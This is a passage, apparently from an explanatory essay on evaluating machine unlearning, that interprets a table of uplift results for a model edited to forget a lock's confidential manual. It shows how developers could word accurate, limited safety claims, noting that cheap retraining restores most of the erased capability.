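| A model retrained for $50 on 50 guides to other locks | 9% | 58% | 44% | 17% |

In the first row, the erased model is no better than the never-trained one and adds only one point to what people manage without AI. With groups of this size, the true increase could be as high as about 5 points.

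In the second row, the residual score is (46 − 45) / (68 − 45), or 4 per cent, so the edit seems to have removed nearly everything the model learned from the manual. But sampling error could hide a difference of 11 points, nearly half of the original advantage. The edited model still helps a burglar who has the repair guide, adding 24 points to the score with the guide alone. Almost all of that gain comes from general skill at explaining instructions, so a better edit would hardly reduce it.

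The third row shows what the edit left behind. Guides to other locks gave the never-trained model little help with this one, but after the same retraining the erased model kept (44 − 17) / (58 − 17), or 66 per cent, of the original advantage. If a probe also read the number of pins in the lock more accurately from the erased model than from the never-trained one, that would be consistent with this result, but it wouldn't change the risk from people who have only the text chat.

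Several statements that sound reasonable are wrong or misleading here:

- "We have removed the model's ability to help people open the Corvane lock." The second and third rows contradict this, and it doesn't say who the people are or what they have.
- "The service is safe with documents, because the erased model does no better than one that never learned about the lock." The table bears out the second half, but the first half needs the comparison with people who have no AI, and there the model more than doubles the success rate.
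- "The edit failed, because the model explains how to open the lock once a user attaches a repair guide." A critic might write this, but a never-trained model does the same.

For the text-only service, the developer could write: "Of 200 untrained adults who used the chat for two hours without documents, 5 per cent opened the lock, compared with 4 per cent of a similar group without AI. The difference is unlikely to be more than 5 percentage points. This result does not cover people who have a repair guide or the model's weights."

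For the service that accepts documents, the developer could accurately say, "Using the erased model and a public repair guide, 46 per cent of untrained adults opened the lock, compared with 22 per cent using the guide alone. We found no clear difference from a model that never trained on the lock. We rely on a filter to block these requests." The developer would then have to test the filter. If it wanted to publish the weights, it would have to say that $50 of retraining on guides to other locks restores most of the capability, which is a good reason not to publish the weights.

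The lock's manufacturer might want to know only whether its confidential manual is still in the model. The third row suggests that much of it is, even if the erased model never recites a line. The developer couldn't honestly tell the manufacturer that the manual had been removed, although the developer's statement about the text-only service would still be true.
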